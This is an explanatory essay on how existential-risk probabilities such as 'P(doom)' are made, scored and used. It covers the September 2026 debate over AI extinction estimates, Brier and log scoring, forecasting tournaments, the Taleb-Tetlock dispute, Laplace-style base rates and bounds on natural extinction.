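# Forecasting existential risk: how the probabilities are made, tested and used

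## What an existential-risk forecast is and why it is hard to test

An existential-risk forecast is an estimate of the probability of human extinction, or of some other disaster from which humanity would never recover, usually by a given date. People have made such forecasts about nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence. They are all hard to test because the event has never happened, and if it did, there might be nobody left to check the forecast. This problem concerned specialists for years before it became a subject of public debate in September 2026.

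On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after about three years in research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research into making AI systems do what their developers intend, known as alignment science, agreed and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported both posts the next day. Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026) cites a Bloomberg figure that Coxon's post passed 150 million views within two days, and reports that a Pentagon official dismissed the episode as a doom loop.

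Others took it more seriously. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly and soon, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told readers not to worry about that scenario, though he credited Coxon with showing what people inside the labs think. Much of the argument was about motive. Because Anthropic was weeks from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, many readers took Hubinger's post for a blunder or fear marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The number was not new. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, compared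 it with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, and at 10% when the question was about losing control of AI.

Motives are easier to argue about than the number. What does "more than 10%" mean here, and how could anyone check it?

### What the number refers to

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster. The term started as an inside joke in rationalist circles in the late 2000s, according to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, and it still has no fixed definition. Some people mean the death of every human, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). So two people may disagree completely even though both answer 20%, or agree in substance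 even though one answers 5% and the other 30%.

Researchers try to distinguish between extinction, existential risk and global catastrophe. Extinction is the death of every human being. Existential risk is the chance of either extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Humanity living permanently under machines it cannot overrule might count as such a loss. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) similarly defines AI existential safety in terms of risks at least comparable to extinction in moral significance. Most forecasting studies define a global catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, which would be over 800 million people at today's population. Humanity could still recover from such an event, so a global catastrophe need not be an existential one.

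These distinctions are easily lost. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the same 25% as a chance of human extinction. If staff at an institute that runs forecasting tournaments can confuse the two outcomes, newspaper readers are likely to confuse them too.

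Hubinger's deadline was also misreported. "Within the next decade" runs to September 2036, but Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, gave it as 2030, perhaps by confusing it with Coxon's "end of the decade". His probability is imprecise too, because ">10%" fits a belief of 11% and a belief of 60% equally well. His forecast was about future AI. Manx Radio reported his view that "the risk from present models is low" and that his worry was a superintelligence arising from AI that builds smarter versions of itself.

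The standard way to remove this kind of vagueness is to write a forecast question. It describes an event precisely enough that a stranger could later decide whether it happened, and it has a closing date. Question resolution means judging the question true or false under criteria written in advance. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did much to establish the practice. He noticed early that expert pundits were often too vague to be held to account (Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*), so he tied each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and waited.

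Hubinger's post would convert fairly well into a forecasting question. "Will AI kill all humans before 8 September 2036?" has an event and a date. Whoever writes the question would still have to decide what counts as AI doing the killing, such as whether to include a terrorist group using a chatbot to design a virus. The usual accounts of how AI could end the world include both misuse by people and loss of control over machines, and a forecaster who counts only loss of control should give a lower number.

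### Counted frequencies and degrees of belief

Shendruk called P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and contrasted it with the chance of rain or of dying in a plane crash. The contrast is sound, but it needs explaining because people use the word "probability" for both kinds of number.

A measured frequency comes from counting. In 1662 John Graunt worked through London's parish death records and found that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation, as the Cosmos Institute points out. A degree of belief, by contrast, expresses how confident a person is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, puts the risk from AI at 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone who offers such numbers is "really just making a wild guess".

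The usual way to give a degree of belief some content is to imagine a bet. Take a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who believes in the event to degree *p* expects the ticket to return

*p* × $1 + (1 − *p*) × $0 = *p* dollars,

so *p* dollars is the price at which that person would as soon buy the ticket as sell it. Real markets trade tickets like this on elections. The psychologist Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, used one to show how large the extinction numbers are. The blogger Scott Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity between one in five and one in three, without a date. That makes it likelier, Pinker observed, than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination.

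Degrees of belief must still obey some rules. Anyone who gives extinction by 2036 a higher chance than extinction by 2050 has made a mistake, since extinction by 2036 would also count as extinction by 2050. But this is a weak test, because Hubinger's 10% and a sceptic's 0.1% can both pass it.

A stronger test needs many forecasts from the same person. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of a hundred unrelated events, about ten of them should happen. Forecasters call this agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies calibration, and an outsider can check it. A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within about a year. A domain expert, such as Hubinger, is a specialist in the subject of the question, whatever their forecasting record. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk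 vibes*, objects that when a head of alignment science says "10%", the public assumes it is an expert estimate, even though no field has a track record of predicting such an event.

Gold is right about the track record, but the number still shows how worried a well-placed person is, and vaguer language shows less. That same month, the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he believed AI could kill all humans. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), written by a critic of the company, reports that the closest he came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong is "not all that high". He could say that whether he believed the chance was 1% or still believed it was 25%.

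### Four obstacles

The most obvious difficulty is that there are no past cases. Epidemiologists arguing about COVID could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology, as Gold says, and airlines have a century of crash records. AI has never caused human extinction, and nobody would have survived to record it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish three possible grounds for a probability: inductive (past cases), deductive (an accepted theory from which the number follows) and subjective (judgement). For extinction by AI, they find only judgement. Forecasters can also study smaller disasters, which do occur. Harford suggests they might well learn something about larger disasters this way, though how much is disputed.

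Long horizons take away the feedback that makes people good at forecasting. A meteorologist learns by the next evening whether it rained. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, had questions that close in 2100, and most participants will never see the answer. Even a shorter wait yields surprisingly little. Suppose humanity is alive in September 2036. On Hubinger's view, taken as exactly 10%, that outcome had a 90% chance; on the view of a sceptic at 0.1%, it had a 99.9% chance. An observer who had started out evenly split between the two should now give the sceptic

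0.999 / (0.999 + 0.900) ≈ 53%.

Ten years of waiting have bought three percentage points.

The institute looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would bring the two camps together. It split 22 people into two groups, whose average estimates of the risk from AI by 2100 were about 25% and 0.1%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that the best single question could be expected to close about one point of the 25-point gap. The participants had spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, so ignorance of each other's arguments is unlikely to explain their disagreement.

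Prediction markets can only handle observable events that allow a payout to the winners, as Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, and human extinction allows no such payout. If a ticket pays $1 in the event of extinction, a buyer who turns out to be right is dead. The ticket is therefore worthless both to a person who believes the probability is 30% and to a person who believes it is 0.001%, so we can't infer either person's belief from its price. Reputation doesn't reliably reward accuracy either. A forecaster who gives extinction a probability of zero will look right in every future in which anyone is around to check, while an alarming forecast can earn attention at once. I would not assume that these two pressures cancel out.

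A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Harford retells a story about Louis XI of France, whose astrologer predicted a lady's death so accurately that it alarmed the king. The king decided to execute him, but first asked him to predict his own death. The astrologer answered that he would die three days before the king, and the king spared him. A warning of extinction can similarly lead people to try to prevent it. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and called senators to a briefing in the week after Hubinger's post. If measures like that pass and humanity is well in 2036, Hubinger's allies will credit the warning, his critics will say there was never any danger, and humanity's survival will be consistent with both claims. A warning can also increase the danger. Nolan reports one Anthropic researcher's explanation that companies keep building partly because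 they fear less responsible competitors, so belief in the danger may speed up the race. A forecaster who gives only a probability hasn't said how they expect people to respond to the danger.

### Why planners want the numbers anyway

Money and attention spent on one risk are not available for another. Governments do little about alien invasion, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, and that neglect makes sense only if the chance is low. Karger argues for writing estimates down because people in congressional hearings and policy workshops already assume that these risks are big enough to matter but rarely state how big, which makes it hard to see where they disagree. He compares the exercise to the surveys of professional forecasters that have tracked expectations of inflation and growth since the 1960s. The size of a risk also affects how much effort is worth putting into reducing it. In *How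 worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) reasons that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation, or 0.001 times a population of more than eight billion. That result depends on the 0.1% being accurate, and Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of this kind are too unreliable to guide policy.

### From a question to a plan

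Making and using a forecast takes several steps, and each of the four obstacles interferes with at least one of them. Forecasters first need a way to measure accuracy. This requires a scoring rule, which turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score, and some way to handle events so rare that good and bad forecasters score nearly the same. They also need a starting point, usually a base rate, which is how often such events have happened in some set of past cases. For extinction, they have to argue over which cases belong in that set. Somebody has to word the question, and researchers then put it to a group of people and combine the answers into one figure. Where questions have since resolved, researchers can compare how accurate experts and superforecasters were.

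Many questions will not resolve in time, or ever, so researchers have to find another way to reward honest effort, such as paying forecasters to predict the median answer of another skilled group. Conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event assuming that another happens, can link a distant disaster to things people can watch for now. Risk models break the disaster into steps and put a probability on each. Language models have begun to take over some of the forecasting. Three days after Hubinger's post, the Forecasting Research Institute announced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard on which such models estimate the chances of catastrophe. A planner then has to decide how much spending or delay a figure like "more than 10%" justifies.

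## Scoring rules, calibration and the problem of rare events

Besides calibration, a good forecaster needs discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a city where it rains on half of all days. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast does not help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Scoring rules reward both calibration and discrimination.

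### Two scoring rules

The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and what happened,

(*p* − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and anyone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. (Some tournaments add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles all these numbers.)

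The logarithmic score, measured in nats, is −ln *p* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't, where *p* is the forecast probability. It penalises moderate mistakes much as the Brier score does, but extreme ones far more heavily. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but an infinite log score.

Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Plenty of reasonable-looking rules fail this test. Suppose the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, without the square. A forecaster who believes the probability is *q* and reports *p* then expects a penalty of

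*q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p* = *q* + *p*(1 − 2*q*).

If *q* is below one half, this gets smaller as *p* gets smaller, so the best report is zero. Someone who thought extinction had a 10% chance would do best to answer 0%. Squaring the distance fixes the problem:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*. For the log score, the expected penalty is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope with respect to *p* is −*q*/*p* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is negative when *p* is below *q* and positive when *p* is above it, so the log penalty is also lowest at *p* = *q*.

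### Why rare events defeat both rules

Take an event with a true probability of 1%, and a forecaster who reports 0.1%. A planner would care a great deal about a tenfold error like this. The expected Brier loss from it is

(0.001 − 0.01)² = 0.000081.

Even a forecaster who reported exactly 1% would expect a score of 0.0099, so being wrong by a factor of ten makes the expected score less than 1% worse. The log score is more sensitive. There the expected loss is

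0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014 nats,

on top of an unavoidable 0.056, which makes the expected score about a quarter worse.

If an event has a 1% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 0.1% has a worse expected logarithmic score than one who says 1%, but the difference comes almost entirely from the one case in a hundred where the event happens. There, the 0.1% forecaster scores 2.3 nats worse. In the other ninety-nine cases, the 0.1% forecaster scores 0.009 nats better, and slightly better on the Brier score too. Anyone ranking the two after a typical run of history, in which the event doesn't happen, would therefore put the wrong forecaster first.

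If humans go extinct, nobody is left to penalize forecasters who gave extinction a low probability. A forecaster who believes the probability is *q* and reports *p* therefore has an expected log penalty of −(1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). This is lowest at *p* = 0, as is the expected Brier penalty. Neither rule is proper for such a question, so researchers have looked for ways to score forecasts without outcomes.

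For rare events that people would survive to record, a large number of questions could in principle make up for the weak signal. If *n* independent questions each have a true probability of 1%, the chance that none of the events happens is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at *n* = 299. It takes about 300 questions without a single event to rule out 1% at 95% confidence, and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the number of questions needed is three divided by the probability.

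Moore and colleagues analysed data on 344 questions from three years of a well-funded government tournament. At that pace, 3,000 questions would take 26 years, even if every one concerned a rare event. The questions would also have to be independent, but nuclear war in 2030 and nuclear war in 2031 share most of their possible causes, so two questions about them provide little more information than one.

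### What the tournaments established

The best evidence that some people are better at forecasting than others comes from tournaments that ran from 2011 to 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid five university teams to forecast hundreds of world events and compared their Brier scores. A typical question was who would become president of Russia in 2012. One team, the Good Judgment Project, did so well that IARPA stopped funding the other four after the second year.

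In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (2019), Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, who belonged to the winning team, attribute its success to picking talented people, training them in probabilistic reasoning and having them work in teams. They also credit the algorithm that combined the forecasts, which gave more weight to people with better records and could push the average closer to 0 or 1. At the end of each year the project moved its top 2%, the superforecasters, into elite teams. They stayed accurate across hundreds of questions, whereas their scores should have slipped back towards the average the following year if they had got there by luck.

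The project's ordinary volunteers were also well calibrated. Moore and colleagues examined 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people. On average, these people were 65.4% sure of the answer they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. The project had randomly assigned people to receive an hour of training or none, and to work in teams or alone. Untrained people working alone were overconfident by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points for trained people in teams.

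None of this tests forecasts of 1% or less. IARPA chose questions about events that it judged to have a 10% to 90% chance of happening, and regarded anything outside that range as too easy. This was sensible for a competition, because mid-range questions quickly separate good forecasters from bad ones. As a result, a superforecaster's record consists mostly of questions very different from the question of whether AI will kill all humans before 8 September 2036.

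The tournaments gave mixed evidence about forecasts near 0% and 100%. When volunteers said they were absolutely certain, they were right only 84% of the time, compared with 90% when they said 95%. Many of these errors came from forecasts made soon after a question opened. Superforecasters seem to have used the scale more carefully. Rounding their forecasts to the nearest 10% made them less accurate, so the finer distinctions contained information. But telling 0.1% from 1% is a very different skill from telling 23% from 30%, and I know of nothing in these tournaments that tested the former.

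### Looking decades ahead

The tournament questions also stayed open for only 114 days on average. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reproduces an unpublished chart of the project's accuracy at different times before questions closed. About 375 days before closing, regular forecasters did roughly no better than chance at picking the right side. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and were about as accurate then as they were at 125 days. Their skill may therefore fade slowly over a year, but existential-risk questions cover decades.

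Muehlhauser looked for studies of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Many of the old forecasts were too vague to judge. For example, a 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 didn't specify how accurate they had to be. Most forecasters gave no probabilities, few studies had a baseline for comparison, and often nobody seems to have planned to check the answers. Open Philanthropy commissioned a new study to do better, but it also had problems. One forecast from 1975 was that three deep-space stations would have certain antennas in 1985. The study marked it wrong because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

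Tetlock's own study of political experts, published as a book in 2005, is better designed. The scores that Muehlhauser takes from the book show that the experts weren't very good at either short or long forecasts, and were somewhat less accurate on the long ones. For forecasts one or two years ahead, their probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on average; for longer forecasts, mostly three to five years, the gap was about 16 points. Discrimination, measured as the share of variation in outcomes that the forecasts explained, fell from roughly 16% to roughly 13%. This is a gentler decline than people often cite the study as showing, which is that expert accuracy falls to chance after five years. Tetlock himself has written that it declined "toward chance".

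Some of Tetlock's questions ran for 25 years and had resolved by 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which borders would change. Specialists clearly beat generalists on nuclear weapons, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. They gave Pakistan a 71% chance of becoming a nuclear power within 25 years and North Korea 72%, while generalists gave 51% and 52%. Specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes.

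In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues measured discrimination separately, as the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Between the 5-year and 25-year forecasts, the nuclear specialists' score fell only from 0.98 to 0.97, and the generalists' from 0.93 to 0.89. For border changes, the score fell from 0.86 to 0.75. Long-range forecasting is evidently possible on some subjects. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb follows fairly regular steps, which specialists can learn to recognise, while borders change for many different local reasons.

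I would be cautious about taking much comfort from this. The 1988 group had 13 people, four of them specialists, and the 1997 group had 34. Only three countries acquired nuclear weapons. The researchers deliberately picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and about 12% of the 25-year nuclear questions came true, a rate far above most estimates of extinction risk. Forecasters also had to answer in steps of 10%, so someone who believed 4% and someone who believed one in a million both had to write 0. Zeros made up 65% of all answers. The researchers replaced each 0 with 1% to avoid infinite log scores, so the log scores can't distinguish between these beliefs either.

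One question in the 1997 survey, on the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, comes closer to existential risk. Proliferation specialists put the probability at 11% by 2022, and the others put it at 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, with a Brier score of 0.01 against 0.06 across the 10- and 25-year forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with 0.85 against 0.73. A single event can therefore determine which group scores better, and its absence proves little about the true risk. If that risk had been 5% a year, the world would have had a 28% chance of getting through those 25 years without a nuclear attack.

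The same study recommends using log scores for catastrophes because they penalize a miss more heavily and so give forecasters a stronger incentive to avoid one. This makes sense for nuclear attacks that leave survivors, though the heavier penalty applies only if an attack happens.

### The dispute between Taleb and Tetlock

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, thinks this whole line of research is useless for such risks. His objection starts from the difference between an event's probability and the harm it does. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019), a trader tells his boss that the market will probably go up, and the boss is furious to discover that he has bet on it going down. The trader made the bet because a fall, though unlikely, could be enormous.

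The difference matters most for quantities with fat tails, where a few extreme cases account for much of the total. In the standard model, the chance that a disaster exceeds some size *K* shrinks in proportion to *K*^−α, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. For α above 1, the average size of the disasters that exceed *K* is

α/(α − 1) × *K*.

With α = 3, the average size of events above *K* is one and a half times *K*. With α = 1.15, a value Taleb uses in one illustration, it is nearly eight times *K*. At 1 or below, the average is infinite. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, report an estimate below 1 for deaths in pandemics. The true average must be finite because the population is finite, but the estimate implies that the average of past death tolls is a very poor guide to the next one. They calculate that even at α ≈ 1.13, it would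 take 10¹⁴ observations to estimate the average as reliably as 30 observations do for a bell curve.

A forecaster might be excellent at judging whether a pandemic will kill more than ten million people and still have no idea how many deaths to expect. Taleb and his co-authors accept that the Brier score suits yes-or-no questions, but they reject the use of tournaments to assess extreme risks, which they call a "masquerade" that "violates elementary probability theory".

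*False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) replies that nobody had claimed to be doing that. IARPA wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, and on more than 400 of them the project's Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals, including a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. The paper then argues that the two approaches fit together, using signal detection theory, which studies how well people pick out real signals from noise. Anyone who sounds an alarm must trade off missing real threats against reacting to false ones, and better forecasters can miss fewer real threats for the same number of false alarms. The figures below come from the paper's hypothetical curves, which are loosely based on tournament results. In these curves, superforecasters separate real threats from false ones twice as well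 as regular forecasters do (a *d*′ of 1.0 against 0.5, in standard deviations).

| Real threats caught | False threats that set off the alarm: superforecasters | False threats that set off the alarm: regular forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

On this account, forecasters improve the trade-off between catching threats and avoiding false alarms, and policymakers choose the balance they want. But superforecasters have a smaller advantage when a cautious planner wants to catch nearly every threat. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 possible threats are real. Catching half of them would mean about 158 false alarms with superforecasters and 307 with regular forecasters. Catching 99% would mean about 891 and 950 respectively, so the planner would react to nearly every possible threat with either group.

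These curves also rely on tournament skill carrying over to rare threats. Tetlock and his co-authors concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and say that neither side knows how quickly this happens. Nobody had tested it at the time. In the XPT later that year, superforecasters and specialists answered questions about existential threats, as *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes, but most of the long-run questions are still unresolved.

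The stronger argument from Tetlock and his co-authors is that Taleb can't do without probabilities either. Taleb and his co-authors favour precaution against risks that could ruin everyone, but they admit that some claims of such risks are frivolous, so they need a way to identify those. People have told worst-case stories about genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, and a society that acted on all of them would have to give up much of its technology. Anyone who takes one story seriously and dismisses another has judged how likely each is, even without giving a number. Tetlock and his co-authors would rather state the number openly so that people can dispute it. They ask what a prudent US president would have done in autumn 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised his probability of a pandemic the next year from 1% to 10%.

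In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) deny that the two approaches are complementary. They argue that a change in the shape of a distribution can make disasters rarer while increasing the expected harm, so someone tracking only the probability would miss the growing danger. They also question whether refining the probability of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would affect any practical decision. Often it wouldn't, but the example is hardly a fair test, since a move from 1% to 10% could easily change a decision. The two sides also disagree about a paper that Taleb and Tetlock wrote together in 2013. Tetlock cites it as recognising that the approaches are complementary, while Taleb says it argues the exact opposite.

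I think Taleb's point about harm matters less for existential risk than it first appears. It applies well to global catastrophes, since "more than 10% of humanity" covers everything from 800 million deaths to eight billion, but extinction is a yes-or-no event, and the death toll can't go any higher. His point about data is much harder to answer. Tournament results can't show that anyone can tell a 1% chance of extinction from a 0.1% chance, and the sample sizes above suggest that they never will.

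Taleb's preferred method is also hard to apply to AI. He and his co-authors would reserve extreme precaution for a defined class of fat-tailed risks that multiply and spread, and they can place pandemics in it by fitting a curve to past death tolls. There is no such series of AI catastrophes, so anyone who puts AI in that class, or leaves it out, has to argue by analogy.

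## Base rates for events that have never happened

A simple count of past cases gives human extinction a base rate of zero. That can't be the right forecast, since a building that has stood for twenty years may still fall down. Forecasters need a rule that assigns a small probability to an event that has never happened, and the oldest such rule comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace.

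Laplace used his rule of succession to calculate how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days. As *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) recounts, he added that anyone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident than the rule allows. People who apply the rule to extinction often omit this caveat.

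### Laplace's rule

Suppose an event has the same chance *p* of happening every year, and that at the start every value of *p* from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. The chance of *n* years without the event is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a long quiet run makes small values of *p* more credible. Rescaled to add up to 1, the credibility of each value is (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get the chance that the next *m* years are quiet too, multiply by (1 − *p*)ᵐ and add up over all values of *p*:

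∫₀¹ (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

The chance of at least one event is whatever remains,

*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

AI research conventionally dates from a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College, so it has gone 70 years without causing human extinction. For the next ten years, the formula gives 10/81, or 12.3%. That is close to Hubinger's "more than 10%", though calculating it requires no knowledge of how AI works. If we instead use the roughly 300,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has gone without dying out from any cause, the formula gives 10/300,011, or about 0.003%, which is lower by a factor of about 3,700.

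The choice of time unit explains little of this gap. Counting months instead of years gives 120/961, or 12.5%, for AI. The unit matters more when the record is a few units long. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for one decade without an earthquake. One counts a single decade and puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at 33%, while the other counts ten years and gets 48%. Sevilla and Erdil fix this by dividing time into ever shorter intervals, which turns the formula into *t*/(*T* + *t*) for *T* quiet years and *t* years ahead. For AI this gives 10/80, again 12.5%.

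So nearly all of the difference comes from the reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes the base rate. The 300,000-year class makes sense if this year is about as dangerous as a typical year of the Stone Age, which is a reasonable assumption for asteroids. It is absurd for AI, which has existed for only the last 70 of those years. In *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, similarly argues that the years before 2003 shouldn't count as evidence that the Gherkin, a London tower finished that year, won't collapse.

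The 70-year class has the opposite fault, because it assumes that a program from 1956 was as likely to end the world as the systems of 2026. Starting the count later makes matters worse, since having fewer years without a catastrophe raises the estimated risk. With a start in 2020, the ten-year risk rises to 10/17, or 59%. For a technology invented today, the same calculation gives a 91% chance of human extinction within a decade.

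Davidson traces such results to the starting assumption that all values of *p* are equally likely, which implies a 50% chance of the event in the very first year. The rule would have given even odds of nuclear war in 1950 and of the Gherkin collapsing as soon as it opened. He would choose a more sensible first-year chance, 1/*M*, by looking at comparable cases. The formula then becomes

*m*/(*n* + *m* + *M* − 1).

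In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) used this approach to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson preferred a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, based on classes such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. His central estimate was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. Applying the same 1 in 300 to extinction gives 10/379, or 2.6%. This is probably still too high as a starting point, since extinction by AI would seem to require something like AGI and then a disaster.

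Davidson also tried defining trials by measures other than calendar time. Using his central estimates for the chance of success on the first trial, he got a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 when he counted calendar years, 8% when he counted researchers' working years, and 15% when he counted growth in computing power. Changing the unit from years to months is harmless, but changing it to computing power assumes that a decade of rapid growth contains many more chances for the event to happen than a decade of slow growth.

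Laplace's rule also gives no weight to the possibility that the event can never happen. The probability of "never" stays at zero however many years pass without the event, as *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) shows. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed putting half of the initial belief on "never" and spreading the rest evenly across the possible probabilities, as Laplace did. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) reconstructs his proposal. After 70 years without the event, only 1/72 of the belief remains on "it can happen", so the ten-year risk is 0.17%, compared with 12.3% under Laplace's rule. Starting with just 10% on "never" would give a risk of 1.4%.

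| What the forecaster assumes | Chance of extinction in the next ten years |
|---|---|
| AI research since 2020, Laplace's rule | 59% |
| AI research since 1956, Laplace's rule | 12.3% |
| AI research since 1956, 1-in-300 chance in the first year | 2.6% |
| AI research since 1956, even odds that it can never happen | 0.17% |
| *Homo sapiens*, all causes, Laplace's rule | 0.003% |

Haldane's version suits a question like whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, where each confirmed case supports a general law. It suits AI less well, because seventy years without a catastrophe are strong evidence for "never" only if a dangerous technology would have been dangerous from the start. AI that was harmless in 1956 but could be lethal in 2030 fits neither of Haldane's hypotheses.

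### The limit on natural extinction

Humanity's long survival record is useful for estimating the risk of extinction from natural hazards. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) assume a constant yearly extinction rate μ, so that the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). They then look for rates that would have made humanity's survival to date unlikely. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about one in a million, so they conclude that the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so the true rate is probably below that too, though this limit is less certain. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago lowers the less certain limit to 1 in 870,000.

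These are limits on the rate rather than estimates of it, but they cover every natural hazard at once, including any that nobody has thought of. Other evidence fits them. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million. Supervolcanic eruptions happen more often, every 17,000 years by one estimate, but humans lived through the largest of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived before and after it.

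The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Surviving two hundred thousand years without nuclear weapons or AI isn't evidence that either is safe. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make a rough comparison using President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk in 1962 would still have been more than four times their most cautious limit. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, so the comparison makes it plausible that human-made risks exceed natural ones but doesn't measure them.

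The limits still constrain estimates of risks with both natural and human causes. Someone who claims that a natural disease has a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must also claim that modern conditions, such as air travel, have made this at least 14 times as likely as it used to be.

### Survivorship and the anthropic shadow

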